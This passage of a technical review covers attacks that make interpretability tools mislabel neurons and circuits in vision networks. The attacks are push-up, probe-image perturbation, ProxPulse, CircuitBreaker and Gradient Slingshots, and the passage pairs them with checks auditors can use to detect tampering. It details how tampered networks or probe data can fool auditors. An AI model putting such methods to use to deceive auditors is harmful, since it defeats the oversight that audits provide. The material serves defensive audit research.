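Here E is the set of marked top images, p(c | E) is the probability of the caption c for those images, and p(c) is the probability that a person would use c for units in general. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.10 for these images and 0.05 for units in general, while "terrier faces" has 0.02 and 0.0005. The scores are log 2 = 0.69 and log 40 = 3.69, so MILAN outputs "terrier faces". A description can also cover two meanings if both appear among the top images. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), the MILAN paper, looks for units whose descriptions mention dissimilar things, such as animals and vehicles.

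CLIP-Dissect doesn't need human captions. It uses CLIP to measure how well each phrase in a long list matches each probe image, then picks the phrase whose matches best fit the unit's activations. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool as comparing text with the most activating images. CLIP-Dissect's score is a softened version of MILAN's, so images that activate the unit weakly probably have little influence.

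Network Dissection uses images whose regions are labelled with concepts such as "bus" or "wood". For each unit, it finds the threshold that only 0.5% of activations exceed, across all positions in all images, and marks the positions above it. It then computes the intersection over union (IoU) for each concept, which is the area both marked and labelled with that concept divided by the area that is marked, labelled or both. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's label. In the usual set of 63,296 images, 0.5% of the area equals about 316 whole images, far more than nine, but the tool still treats all activations below the threshold as equal.

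INVERT uses the whole ranking. It chooses the concept that the unit detects best, as measured by AUROC, which papers on description tools usually call AUC. It can also combine concepts, as in "dog or fish".

MAIA uses a language model to describe neurons by running experiments. The model proposes a description, tests it on generated or edited images, and revises it based on the neuron's responses. How much of the neuron's activation range these tests cover depends on which images the model tries.

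### One unit before and after push-up

An invented example has one channel and 1,000 probe images, of which 100 show dogs, 20 show goldfish and 880 show other things. The channel's original activation is 40 for every dog image, 5 for every goldfish image and 10 for every other image. The table compares a description based on the top ten images with two scores that use all 1,000. The scores are AUROC, which INVERT uses, and the Pearson correlation between the activations and a list that has a 1 for each image showing the concept and a 0 for the rest.

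| Change to the channel | Top ten show | AUROC, dog | AUROC, goldfish | Correlation, dog | Correlation, goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Dogs | **1.00** | 0.00 | **1.00** | −0.12 |
| Ten goldfish rise to 60 | Goldfish | **0.99** | 0.50 | **0.87** | 0.27 |
| All 20 goldfish rise to 60 | Goldfish | 0.98 | **1.00** | **0.78** | 0.59 |
| All 20 goldfish rise to 60 and dogs fall to 5 | Goldfish | 0.00 | **1.00** | −0.25 | **0.98** |

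If the activations of only ten goldfish images rise, a top-image tool will change its description from dogs to goldfish, while "dog" still scores higher on both whole-range measures. If all 20 rise, "goldfish" scores higher on AUROC too, even though the channel responds to dogs exactly as before. AUROC depends on whether images with the concept outrank the others, so it doesn't matter that there are five times as many dogs as goldfish. Correlation does take the numbers into account, but "goldfish" would score higher on it too if the goldfish rose to 75 instead of 60.

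Real push-up probably resembles the case where all the goldfish rise, since it also promoted goldfish that weren't among the decoys. Using the whole range is therefore not enough to protect a tool like INVERT. Allowing combined concepts isn't enough either, because when all the goldfish rise, "dog or goldfish" and "goldfish" both have an AUROC of 1.00. Their correlations are 0.97 and 0.59, so choosing by correlation would give the fuller description.

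Network Dissection would probably change its label in this example too, because its threshold keeps an area equal to five whole images out of 1,000, and goldfish could fill all of it.

When the dogs also fall to 5, all three methods give "goldfish", and they are right, because the channel has lost its old response.

### Altering the images instead of the network

Srivastava and colleagues imagine an auditor who uses a description tool to look for bias but gets the probe images from the model's developer. The auditor can check the images by eye, so the developer has to alter them invisibly.

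The attack works on one unit at a time. If the unit's label is "bus", the attack changes the pixels so that the unit responds less to regions showing buses and more to regions showing something else, such as beds. It uses the same kind of gradient calculation as synthetic visualization, but limits how far any colour value can move. The main tests limited each change to 2, 4 or 6 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which is too small to see.

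The researchers altered less than 10% of the probe images for Network Dissection. The table shows how many units changed label in the last convolutional stage of two networks, VGG16 (trained to recognize scenes) and ResNet-50 (trained on ImageNet).

| Network | Aim | Limit 2/255 | Limit 4/255 | Limit 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Any other label | 71% | 96% | 96% |
| VGG16 | A chosen label | 8% | 49% | 57% |
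| ResNet-50 | Any other label | 79% | 99% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | A chosen label | 3% | 23% | 32% |

Changing a unit's label is evidently much easier than choosing the new one. The VGG16 percentages are consistent with a sample of 51 of the layer's 512 channels (96.08% is 49 out of 51). Because the attack works on one unit at a time, these results don't show that a single altered probe set could relabel the whole layer.

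For unit 191 of VGG16, the attack changed Network Dissection's label from "bus" to "bed" by altering 2,532 of the 63,296 images, or 4%, with a perturbation limit of 3/255. The IoU for "bus" was 0.15 before the attack, and the IoU for "bed" was 0.17 afterwards. MILAN's description of the same unit changed from "buses" to "beds" after the researchers altered 800 of 36,500 images. These alterations reduced the network's accuracy on the probe images by less than 2%, so an auditor who checked accuracy would be unlikely to notice them. ResNet-50 was somewhat harder to attack if its training had included similarly altered images. At a limit of 4/255, 76% of the labels in its third stage changed, compared with 99% for the ordinary network.

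Srivastava and colleagues found that even faint random noise changed some descriptions. Adding it to every probe image (with a standard deviation of 0.02, where pixel values run from 0 to 1) changed MILAN's descriptions for 29% of the channels in the VGG16 layer and Network Dissection's labels for 6%. The 29% probably includes some harmless rewording, because the researchers counted a description as changed if an automatic measure of text similarity fell below a cutoff. This rule counts going from "plants" to "green grass" as a change.

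### Why altered data and altered networks are different problems

This attack doesn't change the network's weights, so the objection to push-up that the neuron itself has changed doesn't apply. The new label is wrong about how the neuron responds to ordinary photographs. An auditor can defeat the attack by using their own images. That wouldn't work against push-up, because the altered weights also affect the neuron's responses to clean photographs.

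The experiment is still relevant to altered networks because Network Dissection calculates a label only from the activation maps and the labelled regions. If fine-tuning could give a unit the same maps on clean images that Srivastava and colleagues got from altered ones, the label would be the same. Changing the activations on less than a tenth of the images is therefore enough to change most labels in the later layers. We don't know whether fine-tuning could make those particular changes while preserving the network's answers.

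### Would a benchmark notice?

If someone proposes a description, a benchmark can score how well it fits the unit. CoSy uses an image generator to make pictures of whatever the description mentions, then compares the unit's activations on those pictures with its activations on a control set of photographs. It reports the AUROC and the mean activation difference:

MAD = (mean on generated images − mean on control images) / standard deviation on control images

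Kopf and colleagues first tried CoSy on output neurons, whose correct descriptions are the class names. These had an average AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on four networks, while random descriptions scored 0.44 to 0.49. The researchers then tested three tools on the second-to-last layers of six unmanipulated networks, using 50 neurons from each:

| Tool | Average AUROC, lowest to highest network | Average MAD, lowest to highest network |
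|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.44 to 0.65 | −0.08 to 1.11 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.78 to 0.95 | 1.29 to 4.98 |
| INVERT | 0.73 to 0.96 | 1.67 to 4.62 |

MILAN did little better than chance, partly because it often gave vague descriptions, such as "white areas", that are hard to turn into pictures. Its descriptions can therefore be poor even without tampering. INVERT had an advantage on AUROC because it maximizes that score.

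CoSy could miss a false description after push-up. In the invented channel, push-up has raised all the goldfish to 60. If generated pictures activate the channel as strongly as photographs do, and the control set is the 1,000 probe images, "goldfish" has a MAD of 4.1 and "dog" has 2.3. From its score, a reader would conclude that "goldfish" is an excellent description, and would not learn that the channel also responds to five times as many images of dogs.

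*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) found this kind of blind spot in many of the scores that researchers use. Its tests start with a correct description, represented as a list of the images it applies to, and damage that list in one of two ways. The missing-labels test removes about half the images, which makes the description too narrow. The extra-labels test adds about as many wrong images as there were correct ones, which makes the description too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases, and the paper required it to fall for more than 90% of units.

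| Score | Falls when labels are missing | Falls when there are extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top images that fit the description | 99% | 0% | No |
| AUROC, as in CoSy and INVERT | 53% | 100% | No |
| MAD | 60% | 99% | No |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Yes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Yes |

The percentages are averages over real units in vision and language models. Both of CoSy's scores fail the missing-labels test, which is the more relevant one here because "goldfish" is too narrow a description of a channel that responds to dogs and goldfish. Oikarinen and colleagues say that polysemantic units generally lead to this kind of error. The share of top images that fit the description passes the test, but only because the test removes labels at random, including from the top images. After push-up, the missing labels would all belong to dogs further down the ranking, so "goldfish"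 would still fit every top image.

Changing CoSy's formula wouldn't be enough to fix this, because the evaluator knows which images were generated to show the concept but not which control photographs also contain it. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that this limits benchmarks that use generated images to scores that fail the missing-labels test. *LINE* (2026), which describes units with the help of a language model and generated images, still evaluates its descriptions with CoSy's two scores, AUROC and MAD.

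### Descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features

The newest description tools for sparse autoencoders still depend heavily on top images. In *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a user highlights part of a picture, and the system finds the features most active there and shows existing images that activate them most. Looking at features instead of neurons doesn't necessarily remove the problem of several meanings, since *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* reports polysemanticity among its features too.

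Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapt a method from language models that both describes a feature and scores the description:

1. Divide each image into a grid and have a model caption every square.
2. Find the ten images that activate the feature most on average.
3. Give a language model the captions and activations for five of them, and ask what the feature responds to.
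4. Give a language model that description and the captions for the other five top images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activations.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The researchers checked the score in a user study. They also compared it with the usual interpretability measures for these features and found that those measures didn't correlate with the new score or with one another.

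After a successful push-up, this method could give a false description a high score. Suppose the invented channel were a feature and its top ten images were all goldfish. The language model would be given five of them and would output "goldfish". The test would then use the other five goldfish images and five random ones. The chance that none of the random images shows a dog is 59% (0.9⁵), and "goldfish" would then predict the activations almost perfectly. Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation computed on this mixture of top and random examples fails the extra-labels test, which ordinary correlation passes.

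Altered images may also be a problem for these features. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studies how images altered to fool a CLIP model affect the features of its sparse autoencoders. When the researchers replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model still misclassified most of the altered images, so the features must have carried much of the change that fooled it. But the experiment didn't test whether anyone would describe the features differently.

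### Which tools have researchers tested?

The table gives the position as of October 2026, as far as published work shows.

| Tool | Activations that affect the description | Tested with altered probe images? | Tested on a manipulated network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | Top images | Yes, many descriptions changed | No |
| CLIP-Dissect | Mostly top images | No | No |
| Network Dissection | Above or below a 0.5% threshold | Yes, most labels changed in later layers | No |
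| INVERT | The whole ranking | No | No |
| MAIA | Images chosen by a language model | No | No |
| Chiaburu and colleagues' method | Five of the top ten images | No | No |

Nanfack and colleagues don't report how MILAN or CLIP-Dissect describes a unit after an attack. They do mention that an interpreter might use either tool on a manipulated network, and they used MILAN's descriptions to choose the neurons for their fairwashing attack. Their later paper on ProxPulse groups the attacks known by 2024 by whether they change photographs, synthetic images or circuits, and has no category for descriptions.

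Bareeva and colleagues didn't run a description tool either, but their results suggest that MILAN would often still work after a Gradient Slingshots attack, because most of the top photographs it would describe stayed the same. For the assault rifle feature, the top 100 photographs before and after the attack had a Jaccard coefficient of 0.84, which means that about 91 photographs were in both sets. For the wolf spider neuron, the coefficient was 0.56, which means that about 72 were in both.

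The existing push-up attack would be a much harder test. Researchers could run each tool on all 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth layer, before and after the attack, and count how many descriptions change to goldfish.

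## Which checks could catch a manipulated explanation?

No single check catches every attack described so far. An auditor who has the original network can find most of them by comparing it with the finished one. Without the original, the auditor should start by looking further down a unit's image ranking, where the images it originally responded to will still appear if the new top images have only pushed them down.

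### A fresh set of images

The easiest check is to search images that the network's creator has never seen. This defeats attacks that alter the probe images, but it doesn't defeat push-up, which would probably put goldfish at the top of any collection that contains some. Fresh images may help more against push-down, because some of the old images could have stayed in the top five on the validation set.

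The auditor can also remove images from the probe dataset. If a channel's top images are all goldfish, the auditor can delete every goldfish image and search again. If dogs now fill the top ten, the channel probably still detects dogs. A creator could respond by promoting several subjects, which the auditor would then have to remove one after another.

Testing a network on new images does little to help an auditor who looks only at its answers. Geirhos and colleagues compared their manipulated networks with the originals on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of the same classes as ImageNet, and NINCO, which contains no ImageNet classes. The network with silent units gave the same answer as the original for all 15,878 images. The network with fooling circuits gave a different answer for 48 of the 10,000 images in ImageNet-V2 and 81 of the 5,878 in NINCO. An auditor would need the original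 network to detect even these differences.

### Images from the whole range of activation

An auditor can divide a unit's whole ranking of images into bands, draw ten images at random from each, and look for a recurring subject. This uses only the activations already computed to find the top images.

Suppose a creator has used push-up on a channel that originally detected dogs. The probe dataset has 10,000 photographs, of which 100 show goldfish, 1,200 show dogs and 8,700 show other things. The numbers in the table are invented.

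| Position in the ranking | Activation | Photographs in the band | Typical sample of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 66 to 70 | 10 goldfish | 10 goldfish |
| 11 to 100 | 50 to 66 | 90 goldfish | 10 goldfish |
| 101 to 500 | 38 to 50 | 400 dogs | **10 dogs** |
| 501 to 1,000 | 30 to 38 | 400 dogs, 100 others | **8 dogs**, 2 others |
| 1,001 to 2,500 | 12 to 30 | 400 dogs, 1,100 others | 3 dogs, 7 others |
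| 2,501 to 10,000 | 0 to 12 | 7,500 others | 10 others |

Both the top ten and the top hundred images make this channel look like a goldfish detector. Dogs appear only in the third band, where all ten photographs show them. This is very unlikely to be chance, since dogs make up 12% of the probe dataset and ten random photographs would include about one. A fair description of the channel would be "dogs, and goldfish even more strongly".

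The bands need to be narrow near the top. If the auditor drew ten photographs from the whole ranking instead, they would typically see one dog and nine other things, and they would have a 90% chance of seeing no goldfish.

This check is hard to defeat because the new subject can fill only as many places in the ranking as it has photographs. ImageNet's training set has about 1,300 photographs per class, so goldfish can fill at most the top 0.1%. To hide the dogs below that, the creator would have to promote many more subjects or lower the channel's activation for dogs. If they lowered it for every dog, the channel would no longer respond to dogs, so the auditor would find nothing and "goldfish" would be an accurate description. The network might still detect dogs through other units, but sampling this channel wouldn't reveal that.

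The papers on these attacks give only indirect evidence of how well the check would work on a real network. After the ProxPulse attack, channels in AlexNet's fifth layer still ranked most pairs of images in the same order, which Nanfack and colleagues interpret as a minor change to the channels' behaviour. Much of the old ranking should therefore still be visible below the new top images. In the fourth layer, the attack reversed the order of most pairs, so the lower bands would probably look different too.

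The check should work well against the attack on top photographs outlined by Geirhos and colleagues. In that attack, an added component switches on only above a threshold. If the component switched on for the top 5% of 50,000 photographs, the other 47,500 would activate the unit exactly as before.

Real samples will be messier than those in the table. People in the human experiments struggled even with images at the 99th percentile of a unit's range, and the lower bands of an ordinary unit may not have a clear subject. A second subject shows that the description based on the top images is incomplete, but it doesn't prove tampering either, since ordinary polysemantic units also have one.

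### Photographs as a check on synthetic images

Bareeva and colleagues propose defending against their own attack, Gradient Slingshots, by looking at a unit's top photographs as well as its synthetic image.

In tests on the assault rifle feature and the wolf spider neuron, most of the top 100 photographs were the same before and after the attack. The rifle feature's synthetic image showed a gentoo penguin, but none of its top 100 photographs did, so an auditor who looked at both would have good reason to be suspicious.

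The auditor can't measure this overlap, because that requires the original network. Two examples also can't show how often an auditor would notice the mismatch. Bareeva and colleagues add that their method relies on labelled test images and may work less well on images unlike the training data. Push-up and ProxPulse would also defeat the method, since they change the photographs.

Examining synthetic images more closely doesn't seem to be a good alternative. Bareeva and colleagues tried MACO, a newer visualization method that restricts the optimization differently, on the manipulated "broccoli" neuron of a vision transformer. The images still matched a description of sea lions better than one of broccoli. The synthetic images of ten other output neurons in the manipulated ResNet-50 looked almost the same as before the manipulation, so they would give an auditor few clues. Geirhos and colleagues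 started gradient ascent from a photograph instead of noise, but their silent units still produced nearly identical images across the layer.

### Comparison with another network

An auditor with a copy of the network from before the fine-tuning can run the same photographs through both versions and compare each unit's activations. Judging by the published Kendall-τ scores, this would easily expose the push-down and push-up attacks, which reordered far more images than fine-tuning without an attack did.

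The auditor should compare the units one at a time. If an attack reduced one channel's τ to about 0 and left the other 255 at the control's 0.969, the layer's average would fall only to 0.965.

A low τ doesn't prove an attack, because the control fine-tuning trained the network only to reproduce its own outputs, and training it for a new task could change its units much more. Gradient Slingshots would also be hard to detect this way, since it keeps the activations on photographs close to the originals. The auditor would have to compare the two versions' synthetic images instead, which would show a rifle for one version and a penguin for the other.

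Getting a clean copy of the model may be the hardest part, because the creator would have to supply it and could manipulate that copy too. They could even include the attack loss from the start of training, so that no clean version ever existed.

The auditor could instead train their own network on the same data. Channel 9 in one network has no particular relation to channel 9 in another, so they would have to compare whole layers, for example by checking whether any channel detects dogs. They would also need to train several networks to learn how much ordinary ones differ. Suppose they train ten from different random starting weights and find a dog detector in all ten, but none in the network under review. That is suspicious, but it only shows, at 95% confidence, that ordinary training fails to produce a dog detector at most 26% of the time. To bring that limit below 5%, they would need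 59 networks, all with dog detectors. Training that many is feasible for AlexNet but not for a large modern model.

### Silencing or amplifying the unit

The checks so far test what activates a unit. An auditor can also test how the unit affects the network's output, by setting its activation to zero or multiplying it and measuring how the score for each class changes. This doesn't require the original network.

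Suppose later layers add 0.1 times the activation of the channel in the table to the score for "terrier" and nothing to the score for "goldfish". If a terrier photograph activates the channel at 40, silencing the channel lowers the terrier score by 4, and doubling its activation raises the score by 4. Neither change affects the goldfish score. The network therefore uses the channel as evidence of terriers, even though the channel's top images show goldfish.

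The auditor could also test the channel on goldfish photographs. If a photograph activates the channel at 60, the channel adds 6 to that photograph's *terrier* score. Other units must cancel this, or the network would misclassify goldfish as terriers. When the auditor silences the channel, the photograph's terrier score therefore falls by 6, which would be strange for a real goldfish detector.

An auditor should test an intervention on many images. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that the measured causal effect of a component varies a lot from input to input, and argues that researchers should not treat it as a fixed property of the component. Suppose that silencing a channel lowers a score by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 between photographs. The standard error of the average is 0.63 with ten photographs,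 which is larger than the effect, and 0.1 with 400. The auditor should also silence some random units in the same layer for comparison, as the study of attention heads in CLIP did.

A creator can defeat this check by spreading the old response over many units. In the earlier toy network, twenty extra units took over the dog detector's role, and each one's response to the terrier rose from 1 to 1.2. The network's output for the terrier was 25, so silencing one of these units lowers it by about 5%, compared with 4% before the attack, and an auditor wouldn't notice anything odd. Silencing all twenty lowers the output by 24 for the terrier and by 18 for the goldfish, which shows that together they help to separate dogs from fish, but the auditor would have to guess which twenty to silence.

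### Finding a circuit by pruning

Tracing how the network computes a unit's activation is a more systematic way to find the other components involved. Nanfack and colleagues score the kernels that contribute to a chosen unit, called the head of the circuit. They keep the highest-scoring kernels and prune the rest by setting their weights to zero, so that only a chosen share of the weights is left. They then check that the head's activations in the pruned network still resemble those in the full one.

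The ideal circuit would be the one that minimizes

(1/N) · Σ ‖f(x_i; θ̂) − f(x_i; θ)‖, summed over N training images

Here θ stands for the original weights and θ̂ for the pruned ones. Each weight in θ̂ must either keep its original value or be zero, and only a limited number can be nonzero. Scoring the kernels is a shortcut, since even 100 kernels have about 10³⁰ subsets and trying them all is impossible.

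ProxPulse changes both the top photographs and the synthetic images, but it mostly didn't change the circuits, contrary to what Nanfack and colleagues expected. They drew the circuit for channel 37 of AlexNet's fifth layer, showing the four most important channels in each layer. After the attack, the channel's synthetic image was completely different, but at least half of the channels shown in each earlier layer were the same. The order of the kernel scores also remained strongly correlated with the original order in ten randomly chosen circuits.

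They then pruned the manipulated network until only 30% of the circuit's weights were left. The synthetic image of channel 37 again looked much as it had before the attack. In a circuit from the fourth layer, the effect of ProxPulse also shrank as they pruned more.

Why would removing weights undo an attack? Nanfack and colleagues conclude that ProxPulse makes only a minor modification to the network. An invented example with two weights shows how a minor modification could still control the synthetic image. Suppose the head's activation is

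f = 5u + 0.2v

where u is the signal the unit originally used and v is a signal that the attack has connected to it. On a typical photograph, u is 2 and v is 1, so the scores are 10 for the first weight and 0.2 for the second. But gradient ascent can produce an image where v is 400, and the second weight then contributes 80 to the activation while the first still contributes 10. The synthetic image shows whatever v detects. The scores come from photographs, so pruning removes the second weight first, and gradient ascent has to go back to u.

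This makes pruning an attractive check, because the auditor can compare a unit's synthetic image before and after pruning without having the original network. The evidence is thin, though, because the pictures cover only a few units in AlexNet and show how pruning changes synthetic images, which may differ from how it changes top photographs. Pruned circuits also reproduced their heads' behaviour best when more than half of the weights were left, so with only 30% left the auditor may be looking at a noticeably different unit.

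### CircuitBreaker

CircuitBreaker, the attack on circuits mentioned earlier, has an attack loss with two parts. One uses the ProxPulse loss to *keep* the head's original synthetic image, by holding its activation high around that image. The other is a hinge loss like the one in push-up, but it compares kernel scores instead of activations:

Σ [s(old top kernel) − s(other kernel)]₊

It falls to zero once none of the kernels that ranked highest in the original circuit outranks the others.

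Nanfack and colleagues attacked ten heads in each of AlexNet's third, fourth and fifth layers, one circuit at a time. The attacks hardly changed AlexNet's accuracy, but the ranking of kernels by score afterwards was only weakly correlated with the original ranking, except in the head's own layer. The synthetic images of the channels in the circuits usually changed too, so the channels hadn't just swapped roles.

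An auditor who saw only the new circuit would have little reason to doubt it. For channel 2 of the fifth layer, the original circuit seemed to combine detectors for circular contours with detectors for vertical axes, which made sense because the channel's top images included mosques, teapots and cocktail shakers. The researchers also found the new circuit plausible.

Attacking many circuits together was harder. When the researchers targeted 30 circuits in the fourth layer at once, Kendall-τ between the old and new kernel scores was about 0.6 in the layers before the heads, so about 20% of kernel pairs had switched order. Accuracy fell by 0.69 points, and one of the two circuits they show changed only slightly. The abstract of the 2026 journal version reports a fall in correlation from nearly perfect to about 0.6. In the preprint, that figure comes from attacking the 30 circuits together,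 and circuits attacked separately changed more.

An auditor can make manipulation harder by tracing circuits for many units, because the creator then has to manipulate all of them. But this doesn't help much if the creator only needs to hide one feature, such as the one for assault rifles.

### Circuits with guarantees

Two papers from 2026 offer mathematical guarantees for circuits, though neither was designed to catch a manipulated network.

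Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address the problem that replacing a few images of a concept with other images of the same concept can change the circuit a researcher finds. Their method deletes images at random, finds a circuit using those that remain, and repeats this many times. It includes a component in the final circuit if nearly every run selected it and excludes it if almost none did. Otherwise it makes no decision. The result is a guarantee that adding, removing or replacing up to r images can't change any of the decisions it has made, where

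r = log(1.5 − t) / log p, rounded down

Here p is the probability of deleting each image, and t is the share of runs that must agree. If p is 0.9 and t is 0.95, the formula gives 5.7, so r is 5. If p is only 0.5, r is 0 and the guarantee is empty. The method therefore has to throw away most of the images in each run to guarantee anything useful. (The guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence instead of certainty, because the method estimates the shares from a limited number of runs.)

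The researchers tested the method on ResNets, a vision transformer and the language model GPT-2. They report that its circuits had up to 56% higher accuracy and up to 80% fewer components than ordinary circuits. In the circuit for "African crocodile", the method kept a neuron that responds to teeth and left out an unstable one that responds to birds.

Certifying the circuit would help against someone who adds or alters a few of the images. It wouldn't stop CircuitBreaker, because the guarantee assumes that the weights stay fixed. If an attack has made new kernels rank highest on nearly every subset of the images, the method will certify the new circuit.

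*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead guarantees that a circuit remains faithful under small changes to its input. Its method proved this for all 100 circuits tested. Checking sampled inputs took less time and found circuits of about the same size, but they were much less robust. This guarantee also applies only to the weights the auditor receives.

### Hypotheses, audits and your own models

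Geirhos and colleagues advise using synthetic visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm claims about it, and the same advice makes sense for top photographs. If a channel's top images show goldfish, "this channel detects goldfish" is a reasonable hypothesis. If it is true, new goldfish photographs will activate the channel strongly, no other subject will dominate the activation bands below theirs, and silencing the channel will lower the goldfish score. The manipulated channel in the worked example would pass the first of these tests and fail the other two, so an interpreter who only collected more goldfish photographs would become more confident in the wrong description.

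Geirhos and colleagues also conclude that synthetic visualizations aren't reliable for an auditor, such as a regulator, who didn't train the model, although other researchers had proposed using them for audits.

People who trained a network themselves can rule out manipulation much more easily than people who downloaded it, because they know which losses they used and can keep earlier copies for comparison. For researchers who study their own networks, the ordinary weaknesses of top-k images, such as polysemantic units and the choice of probe dataset, are therefore a bigger concern than sabotage. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks assume bad intent and that most models are developed with good intent, but they argue that the reliability of an interpretability method shouldn't depend on the good intentions of whoever made the model.

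They expect any particular attack to be easy to detect once people know about it, and expect attackers to respond with new versions. This has happened with images altered to fool classifiers, where many defences worked only until someone designed an attack to get around them. Researchers in that field now largely agree that a defence should be tested against attacks designed to defeat it. Bareeva and colleagues' two tests don't meet that standard, because Gradient Slingshots isn't designed to change the top photographs. A harder test would let the attacker change both the photographs and the synthetic image while preserving the unit's function.
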